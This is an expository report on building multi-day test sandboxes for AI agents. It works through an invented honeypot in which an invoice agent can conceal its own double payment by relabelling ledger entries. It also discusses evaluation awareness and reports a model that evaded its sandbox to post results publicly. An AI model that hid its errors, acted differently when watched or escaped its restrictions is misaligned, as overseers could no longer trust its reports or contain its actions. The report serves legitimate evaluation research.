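# Simulated Users, Mocked Services and Compressed Time in Multi-Day Tests of AI Agents

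## What a multi-day agent sandbox is and why it costs so much

A multi-day agent sandbox is a closed computing environment in which testers give an AI agent a job lasting days or weeks and record what it does. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool (a program that opens a file, say, or sends an email), reads the result and chooses the next call. The *harness* is the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, context and memory. The *sandbox* is whatever the tools connect to. An email tool that would ordinarily reach a real mail server and a real recipient instead reaches a server that the testers run, and nothing the agent sends should get out.

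Testing an agent for real weeks with real people and live services is slow, expensive and risky, so testers take shortcuts. Language models play the people the agent deals with. Stand-in programs with their own stored data, known as *mock services*, replace services such as email or banking. Testers save the state of the agent and its surroundings as a *snapshot* so they can restart from it later, and they use a *simulated clock* to skip the hours when nothing happens.

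Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a fictitious software firm of this kind, with its own code host, file store, task tracker and chat server, and with language models as the staff. *ClawMark* (2026) comes closer to a working week, with 100 office tasks that each last two to six simulated workdays. Emails, spreadsheet rows and calendar entries change between days, sometimes without notice to the agent. Both measure whether an agent can do the work. Other tests use the same kind of environment to measure what an agent tends to do when it has a choice.

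### Propensities and honeypots

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. A model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, while its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model may know how to falsify an account, for example, and never do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) covers propensities as ordinary as risk aversion and introversion, but safety testers mostly look for harmful ones such as deception or sabotage. A *propensity evaluation* tests for such a tendency, usually with a *honeypot*. *AutoHoney*, a paper on planting honeypots in working codebases, describes a honeypot as a realistic opportunity to pursue a misaligned goal.

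*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Four models played research assistants inside an AI company and were given safety research to do, with opportunities to do it badly on purpose. Another language model wrote the users' messages and the tools' replies. The testers found no confirmed sabotage, but they cautioned that a model inclined to sabotage might act only when it was highly confident of escaping notice, or might wait for some other trigger (some triggers take days to appear).

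### An invented example: thirty days of invoices

Suppose a fictional furniture maker has an agent handle supplier invoices for 30 workdays, or six calendar weeks. Each morning the harness starts a *session*, one continuous stretch of work. During the session, the agent reads the inbox, matches invoices to purchase orders, enters them in the ledger, schedules payments and leaves notes for the next day. Each evening the harness stops the process and clears the model's context.

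On day 6 a supplier sends a reminder for a £4,200 invoice under a new reference number, and the agent pays it a second time without noticing. On day 23 the finance manager asks the agent to reconcile the supplier accounts, and the supplier's statement shows the overpayment. The agent can tell the manager, or it can relabel the second payment as a deposit on a future order so that the accounts balance and nobody asks about it. The testers let the agent edit old ledger entries as a honeypot, to measure how often it conceals the error.

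The 30 days make one *run*. By day 23 the agent no longer has the context in which it made the payment. Only *persistent state*, which consists of the ledger, the mailbox and the agent's own notes, connects that day to the day of the payment. Existing benchmarks have the same structure on a smaller scale. In *π-Bench* (2026), for example, an episode consists of 20 sessions with one simulated user, and the agent may carry memory from each session into the next.

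### What an hour-long test can miss

The cheapest way to test the invoice agent is to describe the double payment in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do, which takes a minute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answer is a poor guide to what an agent built on that model does. The paragraph states the relevant fact outright, whereas the working agent has to piece it together from a statement, a ledger and old mail. The model also replies with a sentence instead of editing the accounts, as the agent would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question open.

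A better short test starts the agent on the morning of day 23, with a ledger, mailbox and notes that the testers wrote. This would catch an agent that hides any error it finds. It could still miss one whose behaviour depends on how its records and instructions changed over the preceding weeks.

For one thing, the error may have spread. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls small early mistakes "history error accumulation" when they persist in an agent's working state and distort later steps because the agent reuses them as if they were correct. By day 23 the invoice agent may have built two cash forecasts on the wrong balance and quoted that balance to the supplier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) would label the payment a root fault and the forecasts cascades. An honest report on day 23 has to cover all of this, so the agent faces a different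 choice than whether to admit one wrong payment. Testers who write the history by hand have to think of these consequences in advance.

Agents can also lose instructions during a long run. Suppose the manager wrote on day 1 that the agent must report any payment error the same day. Harnesses condense old material to make room for new, and that instruction may be lost before an error occurs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that a compression policy tuned to the current task may not preserve a constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It also describes unwanted behaviour that appeared during internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that an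 evaluation should reflect the length of the runs it is meant to represent.

Behaviour does not always get worse with time, however. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested the expectation that misaligned messages would become more common over a simulated year of commerce between language-model agents. Instead, the odds of such messages fell by about a tenth for every 30 simulated days. If that trend held all year, the odds at the end would be roughly a quarter of those at the start, and a short test would have overstated the problem. It is safer to say only that the rate of misaligned behaviour depends on when in a run it is measured.

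### The four costs of a real run

A propensity is a rate, so a single run is very little evidence of it. Suppose the invoice agent conceals the error in 5% of runs. Ten runs would show no concealment about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and the testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures count only runs in which the double payment happens. If the agent makes the double payment on day 6 in one run out of three, the testers would need about 177 runs.

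The most obvious drawback is elapsed time. Six weeks is a long wait for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and running copies side by side does not shorten it. Some researchers accept the wait. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of agents in parallel for 15 continuous real days, arguing that drift and mutual influence between agents emerge only over time. It also found that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, so some questions may not need the full run, though the day-23 question does.

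Model tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for what a model reads and writes, add to the cost. On *ClawMark*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 0.7 million input tokens per simulated workday, including cached text. At that rate, a 30-day run would use about 21 million input tokens, and 59 runs would use about 1.2 billion.

Human labour grows with the number of runs too. A real run needs a finance manager to give instructions and suppliers to send invoices and answer queries. If these people together spent two hours a day on the test (another invented figure), one run would take 60 hours and 59 runs would take 3,540. Xu and colleagues report that 20 people spent about 3,000 hours over more than two months creating the 175 tasks of their simulated firm. They did this work only once, and anyone can rerun the tasks without hiring people to play the roles.

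Finally, a test can damage real systems. In a live firm, the honeypot would give the agent an opportunity to falsify real accounts, and few firms would agree to host it. Even a test that its designers meant to contain can affect outside systems. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, a model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox's restrictions and posted the results to a public code repository. Staff closed the submission quickly, but other participants in that public benchmark had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

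### What each shortcut saves

The four shortcuts lower different costs, and some of them raise others.

| | Elapsed time | Model tokens | Human labour | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | Lower: replies come at once | Higher: the simulated people use tokens too | Lower in every run | Lower: the agent cannot mislead a real supplier |
| Mock services | Little change alone | Little change | Higher at first, for building | Much lower: no real money or mail moves |
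| Snapshots | Lower: no need to repeat early days | Lower, for the same reason | Lower when people take part | No direct effect |
| Simulated clock | Much lower | Little change | Little change | No direct effect |

Snapshots are the only one of the four that greatly reduces the token bill. To observe the day-23 decision 59 times from scratch, the testers must pay for 59 × 23 = 1,357 workdays of model activity. With a snapshot from the evening of day 22, they pay for those 22 days once and then for 59 versions of day 23, a total of 81 workdays. But all 59 versions share one history, so the testers learn only how often the agent conceals the error after those particular 22 days. A different 22 days might have given a different rate.

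The simulated clock can skip a night or a weekend only when everything the agent might hear from is also simulated, because a real supplier or bank can't be fast-forwarded. The run time is then mostly the time the models take to do the work. The full set of *ClawMark* tasks, about 360 simulated workdays, took between 19 and 33 hours depending on the model. Snapshots can fully reset a test only under a similar condition, because restoring the ledger does not recall an email already sent to a real person.

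Some human labour remains whatever shortcuts are taken. Souly and colleagues used a language model to flag possible sabotage, but when people read a sample of the flagged transcripts, they found that every one was a false alarm.

### Recognition effects and situation effects

Each shortcut replaces part of the agent's world with an imitation, and the imitation can shift the measured rate of concealment.

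It can do so because the agent recognizes that it is artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, separate from a model's propensity to consider the question and act on its belief. Here the term covers both. A *cue* is a feature from which the agent can infer that its surroundings are artificial. Suppose all the suppliers in the invoice test write in the same smooth style, and on day 23 the agent concludes that it is in a test and reports the double payment because somebody is probably watching. The testers then record honesty that the agent might not show at a real firm. This is a *recognition effect*, a distortion that arises because the agent suspects a simulation and acts differently.

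Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, as Li and colleagues point out, because the model has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The invoice agent, for example, might edit the ledger because the ledger is fictional. Testers therefore cannot tell from the suspicion alone whether their figure is too low or too high. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model voiced its suspicion too often for the results to be reliable.

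Suspicion does not always invalidate the measurement, though. Souly and colleagues distinguish test awareness caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool reply, from test awareness caused by the task itself. If a real request to reconcile accounts would look just as much like a test, the agent will be just as suspicious in its real job, and the sandbox still represents that job reasonably well.

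A shortcut can also distort a test when the agent suspects nothing. Suppose the simulated supplier writes only when the agent writes first. A real supplier's bookkeeper would probably have spotted the extra £4,200 in the second or third week and sent a query, copying in the finance manager, so by day 23 there would have been nothing left to conceal. The simulated supplier stays silent, so the agent faces a temptation that real work would often have removed. This is a *situation effect*, a distortion that arises because the shortcut changes the agent's circumstances, whether or not the agent notices. There is some evidence that the other participants in a simulation affect how an agent behaves. Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on the same models behaved differently in a town of mixed models than among copies of themselves, although with only one mixed town the difference could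 be partly due to chance.

A tester can tell the two effects apart by asking whether the distortion would remain if the agent were certain that the firm was real. The answer determines what needs fixing. Better-written emails from the simulated supplier may remove a cue, but the supplier still won't chase unpaid accounts. Making it do so would correct the situation, even if its emails still read as if a language model wrote them.

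## Language models playing users and colleagues

A language model plays the furniture maker's finance manager or one of its suppliers. It receives a description of the person and the conversation so far, then writes the person's next message. Testers call this a *simulated user*, or a *simulated colleague* if the person works alongside the agent. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used language models this way to play the staff of a fictitious software firm. Later work has made the roles more detailed and has begun to compare the models with real people.

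### Writing the part

To simulate the finance manager, testers must decide who she is, what she wants, what she knows, when she will say it, what she remembers and when the conversation ends. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) publish a full specification of a simulated person in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. This person is a customer or employee in Thinkingbox, a sandbox with 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or requesting access to an application.

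The persona and the goal can be brief. In one Thinkingbox task, the customer has a name, an email address and a wish to upgrade a shop membership to get free shipping and reward points. The customer must also stay patient, keep to the same goal, and repeat information if the agent asks for it again. The invoice manager would need more detail, including her job, her way of writing and her wish to have the supplier accounts reconciled by Friday.

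The customer's first message is identical in every run. Any other facts are in a private block that the agent cannot see, so it has to ask for them. Li, Ko and colleagues instruct the model playing the customer to answer only the question in front of it, to use only facts from the private block or the conversation, and to copy names, dates and numbers exactly. If it cannot answer any part of the question, it must reply "I don't know". For example, a finance manager who had agreed a discount with a supplier would mention it only if the agent asked.

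The simulated customer has no tools and cannot see the backend, meaning the databases that the agent's tools read and change. The transcript given to the model playing the customer also leaves out the agent's tool calls and reasoning. A finance manager simulated this way would know only what her private facts included about the ledger and what the agent told her about it.

Within a conversation, the transcript serves as the model's memory, because the model receives all of it again before each reply. The customer cannot end the conversation, but the agent can, by writing a completion marker or calling a tool for that purpose. If the agent does neither, the harness stops the conversation after at most 10 follow-up messages from the customer and records the limit as the reason. When the agent's last message resolves the customer's issue and contains no question, the customer's prescribed reply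 is "Thanks, that solves it."

Every agent in the benchmark meets the same customer, played by GPT-5.4-mini with the same prompt, so that testers can compare agents fairly. Li, Ko and colleagues say that this customer does not deliberately misremember a fact, change its goal or turn uncooperative after repeated failures. That restriction makes sense for a benchmark of task completion, but in the invoice test it would remove behavior the testers want to keep. Suppose the agent relabels the second payment as a deposit and reports that the supplier's account now balances. The report settles the manager's request and contains no question for her, so the simulated manager thanks the agent, whereas a real manager might ask why the firm had paid a deposit.

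### When the simulated person makes mistakes

A model playing a user sometimes departs from its role. Li, Ko and colleagues audited 19,390 messages from simulated users for contradictions and unsupported claims that could affect the task. Two language-model judges flagged 6.3% of the messages. Human reviewers then read 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. They found no such errors in the unflagged messages but confirmed only about half of the flags, so the true rate is probably nearer 3%. The rate may also depend on the agent, since the judges flagged 0.4% of messages in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2.

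An error rate of 3% does little harm in a conversation of four or five messages. But a finance manager who sent one generated message a day would make at least one such error in about 60% of 30-day runs ($1 - 0.97^{30} \approx 0.60$), if errors were independent. If she falsely writes on day 23 that she remembers approving a deposit for this supplier, relabelling the second payment looks like following her account, and the honeypot no longer measures concealment. The model may also repeat a false claim once it is in the conversation, and the audit counted such repetitions as supported.

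Simulated people also lose track of what they are doing. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave models long travel-booking goals to pursue in a fixed order. The simulated traveller might have to ask for the 7 a.m. train, then the 8 a.m. train, and then a taxi if no trains were left. The 500 workflows took between 11 and 38 steps, and a script set in advance which bookings would fail. The assistant on the other side made very few errors, so nearly every departure from the plan came from the simulated traveller.

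Qwen3 235B followed the whole plan in 72.6% of workflows when paired with an assistant that reported only success or failure. When it failed, it had usually skipped a step, given up on an option too early or done things in the wrong order. It did worse on longer workflows. The model followed the plan in 62.8% of workflows when the assistant only named the task that had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant restated the details of each attempt, which served as a memory for the simulated traveller.

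This could distort the invoice test. An agent that wants to hide a payment will presumably say little about it. If the simulated manager relies on the agent's messages to remember what happened, she will lose track of that payment in particular. A real manager might have her own notes. This possible distortion is an inference from the booking experiment, which involved no concealment.

Teja and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model write a short record before each message, stating the current task, what it had tried, how each attempt turned out and what to do next. Across five styles of assistant, average success rose from 80.0% to 93.5%, and the standard deviation between styles fell from 12.4 to 2.0 points. When the record listed the options but omitted the result of the last attempt, success fell to 35.0%, because in half the runs the traveller booked a taxi and then kept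 asking for more. The full record also made the smallest model, with 32 billion parameters, less reliable. Success here means following a fixed plan, but real people backtrack and change their minds, so a simulator could score 100% and still be unlike a person.

### People who last for weeks

By day 23 the finance manager should remember the instruction she gave on day 1. She should know about the supplier's statement only if somebody has shown it to her. Her plans should also have changed, perhaps because an auditor has announced a visit. A Thinkingbox customer needs none of this, since each task is one conversation.

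*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten people in a shared world for 60 days, with six time slots a day. It does not include an agent under test. Each person has fixed traits, such as a background, a personality and habits, and a changing record of goals, plans, relationships, received messages and known facts.

In each slot, a person first learns of any newly visible changes and chooses a goal for the next few hours. The model writes several possible actions with outcomes from good to bad, and the software picks one at random. A second model call checks whether the action could happen. The result updates the person and the shared world, and may schedule a consequence for a later day. All ten people act on a copy of the world frozen at the start of the slot, so nobody can react to what a colleague does in the same slot.

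This setup could fix the invoice test, in which the supplier stays silent. The supplier's bookkeeper would be able to see the extra £4,200, and a month-end check on her schedule could prompt her to query it before day 23.

Gong and colleagues added the random choice because the model preferred actions that turned out well, even when they prompted it to consider setbacks. They continued the simulation for 14 days with and without the random choice. Without it, the share of actions that did not happen as intended fell from 49% to 19%. An office where few things go wrong is a poor place to study how an agent handles mistakes, because there are fewer to report or hide.

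For the 60-day comparison, Gong and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the same model to write the ten people's actions directly. In those versions, 60.5% to 73.5% of actions were near-duplicates of others, compared with 22.3% in E2Sim. E2Sim also produced 21.4 meaningful chains of events per thousand time slots, counting each person's slots separately, compared with 3.9 to 10.3 for the alternatives. Results on consistency were mixed, with the simplest alternative scoring higher than E2Sim (56.5 against 52.1 out of 100) on whether changes in a person's behaviour followed from their experience.

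These figures come from one run of each method. The model that wrote the actions also judged them, and nobody compared the simulated people with real ones. The results are decent evidence that simulated people written by direct prompting become repetitive over several weeks, but little evidence about whether E2Sim's people are realistic. E2Sim is cheap to run. Seven days with ten people cost about $6.83 and took 71 minutes, so at the same rate 30 days would cost about $29 and take five hours.

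A colleague can also be an agent with its own work to do. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes "digital employees" with fixed identities, working hours, monthly and daily plans, and memories that persist from one day to the next. They contact one another by email and Microsoft Teams. The recipient handles a message in its next work cycle and answers from its own memory. If an email fails to arrive, the sender can try Teams instead. An invoice agent with such a manager would sometimes have to decide what to do before the manager replied, as it would in a real office.

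However, Jaye and colleagues left the evaluation of this collaboration to future work, and they ran all their experiments within a single day. With GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, the best version of the employees completed only 17.4% of its office tasks when it had all 46 to do. Newer models would probably do better, but if the agent needs a colleague's spreadsheet during a test, it may still be safer for the testers to prepare it themselves.

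### Simulated customers against real ones

Most of the evidence on how closely models imitate people comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an online shop and an airline. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the correct final state and, when the task requires it, gives the customer the right information. A language model normally plays the customer, but two research groups have replaced it with people.

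Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. On 115 shop tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of almost 9 percentage points is somewhat uncertain, since each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of over 3 points, and Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training.

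They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five. Some of the first gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed occasionally. The second gap is harder to explain that way. The simulator also represented some people better than others. The average gap in success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

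In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people per task. 31 models then played the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with models. It did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

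About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. In one airline task, the agent could not find the trip that the customer wanted to change. The person became curt and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

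Zhou and colleagues measured how closely language models playing users resembled people, combining behaviour, task results and customer ratings into a score out of 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

There are several reasons to treat the exact numbers with care:

- The participants were playing a role and had no refund of their own at stake.
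- Zhou and colleagues kept only human conversations that a language model judged good enough, which may have removed some ordinary confusion along with the careless work.
- They detected frustration and accusation by matching words anywhere in a conversation, so the figures do not show how people respond to a particular error.
- The benchmark's scoring is itself doubtful: participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that it scored as failures.

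Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person on 50 tasks by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, pushing back and showing frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of emotion became rarer and the overall score for resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with an instruction that limited only politeness, which reduced the gap for some of the groups that the simulator had represented worst. It seems that testers can adjust one trait at a time, but they have to recheck the others afterwards.

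### How agreeable people change a propensity test

These experiments measured task completion, not propensities. The table shows the evidence about simulated people, and the last column contains only inferences about what that evidence might mean for the invoice agent.

| Simulated people, compared with real ones | Evidence for the difference | Inferred effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
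| Push back and accuse less | Measured on τ-bench, by matching words | Less pressure: admitting the double payment brings no angry reply |
| Give more information early | Measured on τ-bench | Fewer gaps to fill by guessing, so fewer mistakes to hide |
| Cause fewer of the failures | Measured on τ-bench: 40% of failed conversations, against 62% with people | Fewer chances to blame the manager's own instructions |
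| Never get tired | A design choice in Thinkingbox; not measured over days | Closer oversight: the manager reads the agent's note on day 23 as carefully as on day 1 |
| Never get suspicious | Follows from Thinkingbox's rules; not measured over days | Weaker oversight: a false explanation is unlikely to meet a follow-up question |

An agreeable simulated manager can bias the test in both directions. If she never gets angry, the agent risks little by being honest, so the test may find too little concealment. If she also believes whatever the agent tells her, the agent can conceal things safely, and the test may find too much. The τ-bench results don't show which effect is larger.

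A real manager might read the agent's first few daily notes closely, then tire of them and be skimming by the fourth week. The agent would then have a better opportunity to hide something on day 23 than on day 2. A language model playing the manager removes that change if it receives every note in full and answers each with the same care, which is a serious loss in a test meant to find behaviour that appears late.

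Testers can at least find out whether these traits matter. They could restart the invoice test from the evening of day 22 with a trusting manager, an overworked one and a suspicious one, and compare how often the agent conceals the payment. If the three rates were similar, the manager's character on that day would matter little. The comparison would still miss the effect of the earlier weeks, when a suspicious manager might have taught the agent to expect questions.

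### Cues that simulated people leave

Each of the differences above can also be a cue that the user is simulated. When GPT-5-mini played a customer, 59% of its messages contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's messages. Instructing it to behave more like a person raised its rate to 73%. Zhou and colleagues also describe simulated customers who give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date in one tidy sentence. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

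Long runs can reveal signs of simulation that a single conversation would hide. If one model plays the finance manager and every supplier, they may all write alike, and the agent could notice this over 30 workdays of mail. Thinkingbox's prescribed phrases would become conspicuous if ten people in the same firm wrote "Thanks, that solves it." The repetition that Gong and colleagues found in directly prompted simulated people, whose third week can look much like their second, would also become conspicuous. Timing is another cue, because a simulated supplier can answer within seconds at any hour unless the simulated clock delays the reply.

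The claim that agents notice any of this is an inference. The studies of simulated customers compared texts and outcomes, and did not test whether the agent became suspicious (measured detection rates are a separate matter). Some of the cues may also be weaker than they look. Many real office workers now draft their email with a language model, so polished sentences and long dashes are poor evidence that a manager is simulated. A lack of ordinary mistakes across many colleagues, such as forgotten attachments, would be better evidence.

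### Scripted people and model-played people

Testers can instead write the messages in advance. A scripted supplier sends the same reminder on day 6 and the same statement on day 23 of every run. It cannot invent an approval or drift from its goal, and it uses no model tokens. When 59 runs use the same script, testers can attribute differences in concealment to the agent and its surroundings rather than to a supplier that was more persuasive in some runs.

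Problems arise when the agent asks something the testers did not expect. On day 23, an honest agent might well ask the manager whether she had agreed to a deposit. If the script has no answer, the agent gets silence or an irrelevant reply, which is a cue that it is being tested and also removes the easiest honest way to settle the matter. A manager played by a language model can answer, but reliably only if her private facts cover deposits. The testers therefore have to anticipate the question in either case, though the model needs only the fact and can handle any wording.

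Thinkingbox combines the two methods by scripting the first message and generating the rest. For a 30-day run, it would make sense to script every event the measurement depends on, including the manager's day-1 instruction to report errors, and let models write the ordinary correspondence. Software could also hold back any generated message containing an amount, date or approval that isn't in the person's facts. Thinkingbox asks the model to check its own messages in a similar way before it replies, but the audit found that some errors get through.

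Even then, the results may depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several models in that role, which matters more for propensities than for task success. A 9-point difference between user models is modest when an agent succeeds about 70% of the time. But if changing the model that plays the manager shifted the concealment rate by even half as much, the shift would be nearly as large as the 5% rate the testers were trying to measure.

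## Mocked services and simulated tool responses

The invoice agent deals with software far more often than with people. It opens the mailbox, searches the ledger, pays through the bank and reads the balance. To answer these calls, the testers can install real software, write simplified imitations, have a language model make up the replies, or combine these. Real software is the most faithful but takes a lot of work to set up. Made-up replies take the least work to set up but are the most likely to contradict one another.

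A single balance request shows the differences. Suppose the furniture maker's account holds £18,000, and the agent pays a £4,200 invoice and then asks the bank for the balance. The answer should be £13,800, and the ledger, the invoice and the supplier's account should agree with it, that day and three weeks later.

| | Where the balance is | Cost | How a contradiction arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted real software | In the software's own database | High: testers install it, fill it with data and reset it between runs | An outside service that the software depends on is missing |
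| Hand-written mocks | In each mock's stored data | High at first, for writing and testing code, then low | Two mocks hold different versions of one payment |
| Hybrids | In a record outside the model that writes the replies | Moderate | The record misses or misreads a change |
| Tools emulated by a language model | Only in the transcript | Low at first, then tokens for every call | The model forgets or invents a fact |

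### Real software and hand-written mocks

*Self-hosted* software is real software that testers run on their own machines. An accounting package would store the payment in its database and compute the balance from the stored entries, so the agent would get the same answer each time it asked. Xu and colleagues' fictitious firm is close to this end of the range.

Testers cannot install a bank. If they leave it out, the ledger lists the invoice as paid, but no bank statement shows the money leaving. An agent that reconciled the accounts on day 23 would find the overpayment among dozens of discrepancies that nobody had planned.

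So testers write a mock bank. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has 22 mock services, including email, a calendar, banking and flight booking, which together offer 288 tool interfaces. Each service has its own data model and starts from data that the task supplies. The same services support 200 tasks, with a median length of 29 simulated days. In the invoice test, a mock bank of this kind would subtract £4,200 from the stored balance and return £13,800. *VibeLifeBench*'s scoring programs read the services' data directly. If the invoice test did the same, testers could compare what the agent told the manager with what it did to the ledger.

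A script moves the simulated world forward with four kinds of event. Three of them give the agent a turn: a message from the user, a report from an outside service (such as a change in visa rules), and a notification such as a reminder. The fourth kind, a *mutation*, changes a service's data without alerting the agent. It might mark a flight as delayed or put a phishing email in the inbox. Mutations make up 1,483 of the 7,453 scripted events, or about 20%.

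If a propensity test delivers the supplier's statement on day 23 as a mutation, an agent that never opens the mailbox will not learn of the overpayment and will have nothing to conceal. This would probably happen often. The seven models tested on *VibeLifeBench* passed only 18.5% to 32.0% of the checks that depended on carrying such changes into later plans. These percentages are approximate because *VibeLifeBench* grouped the checks by keywords in their names. Testers should announce the statement with a notification, or count only the runs in which the agent opened it.

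The benchmark also includes tempting shortcuts, such as wiring a fee to a personal account, and the models passed at most 34.8% of the checks on whether they kept to their authority. Many of the most heavily weighted checks also require the agent to leave a lasting record, so an agent can fail one through poor bookkeeping, and the figure doesn't measure a tendency to exceed authority. Scores were low in general, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 32.5 out of 100.

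Hand-written mocks can still contradict one another. Each service keeps its own data, so a payment made through the bank appears in the ledger only if a programmer has connected the two. A fixed script can also contradict the mock bank's records. If the script always delivers a statement showing £4,200 overpaid, the statement will be false in runs where the agent noticed the new reference number on day 6 and paid only once. Testers can write the statement's wording in advance, but software should fill in the amounts from the bank's records.

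The main objection to hand-written mocks is the labour. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni et al., 2026) gives the example of AppWorld, an earlier benchmark of simulated apps, whose developers reported writing about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 unit tests over 14 months. Language models can now do some of this programming, and once the code exists it runs the same way every time. Some domains, such as bank balances, have precise rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of simulated text environments, concludes that in such domains executable code reproduces results and enforces rules better than free-form text does.

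### Emulated tools

In place of a working program, an *emulated tool* uses a language model, which reads a description of the tool and the agent's call, then writes what the tool might have returned. The method goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023 to look for risky behaviour by agents. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describes ToolEmu's test set as having 144 cases and 311 tools in 36 toolkits, and covering nine kinds of risk, including financial loss and breaches of privacy. That is more tools than *VibeLifeBench* offers, and none of them needed a backend.

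When the agent pays the invoice, the emulator might reply that the payment went through and the new balance is £13,800, but it does not store that balance. When the agent asks again, the emulator has to work out the figure from the transcript. This is easy for two calls in a row, but by day 23 the emulator would need the opening balance and every payment since, and if the transcript no longer contained them it would have to invent a figure. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) calls such inventions the dominant failure of tools simulated by prompting alone. One false account or amount can spread through the rest of a conversation because each later turn builds on it.

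Emulators make mistakes even when given the relevant information. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the complete state of a small simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the reply and list every change to the stored data. The test covered 400 calls in 167 systems, and the researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

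The models were right about the data at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but got all the changes right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Accuracy fell from 36% to 72% for a single change to between 0% and 4% for five changes. Paying an invoice could easily involve five: the bank balance, the payment record, the invoice's status, the date paid and the supplier's account.

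The reply was often right even when the data was wrong. One model, GLM-5, gave exactly the right reply to 81.7% of the calls that changed data, but got the data right for only 21.3%. In the invoice test, such an emulator would confirm the payment, and the error would show up later, when the agent compared the bank's records with the ledger.

These figures probably overstate how often an agent would meet a serious contradiction. Liu and colleagues required an exact match, and some of the correct values were clock times that no model could have predicted. A timestamp that was a few seconds off would barely affect the invoice test. How well emulation works also depends a great deal on what the model has to emulate. Li, Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained on records of simple text games predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time.

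Some of the errors would matter, though. In one case, the call was to mark a task as complete. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused it because the task was "already completed", although the data showed it was in progress. In another, it rejected three valid wildlife observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart and the tool's code contained no such rule. An emulated bank could similarly refuse the second £4,200 payment on day 6 as a duplicate, which would remove the honeypot because the agent could no longer overpay the supplier.

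### Hybrids

A hybrid still uses a language model to simulate tool responses but gives it a record that it must not contradict. In *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation*, every fact in the record was either there at the start or created by a tool call with permission to change data. An emulated bank, for example, has to find a payment if the record lists it and return an error otherwise.

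Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, built a similar system for shopping and account management. Two language models handle a request such as adding $200 to a balance. One simulates the tool, using the current record to write the reply. The other reads the whole conversation and updates the record, but only if the reply reported success. It rebuilds the record from the full history each time, because a small error could otherwise carry into the next update.

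In the invoice test, the record would show a balance of £13,800 after the payment, and the emulated bank would look up that figure when the agent asked for it. A contradiction could still arise if the model that keeps the record missed the payment or copied the amount wrongly.

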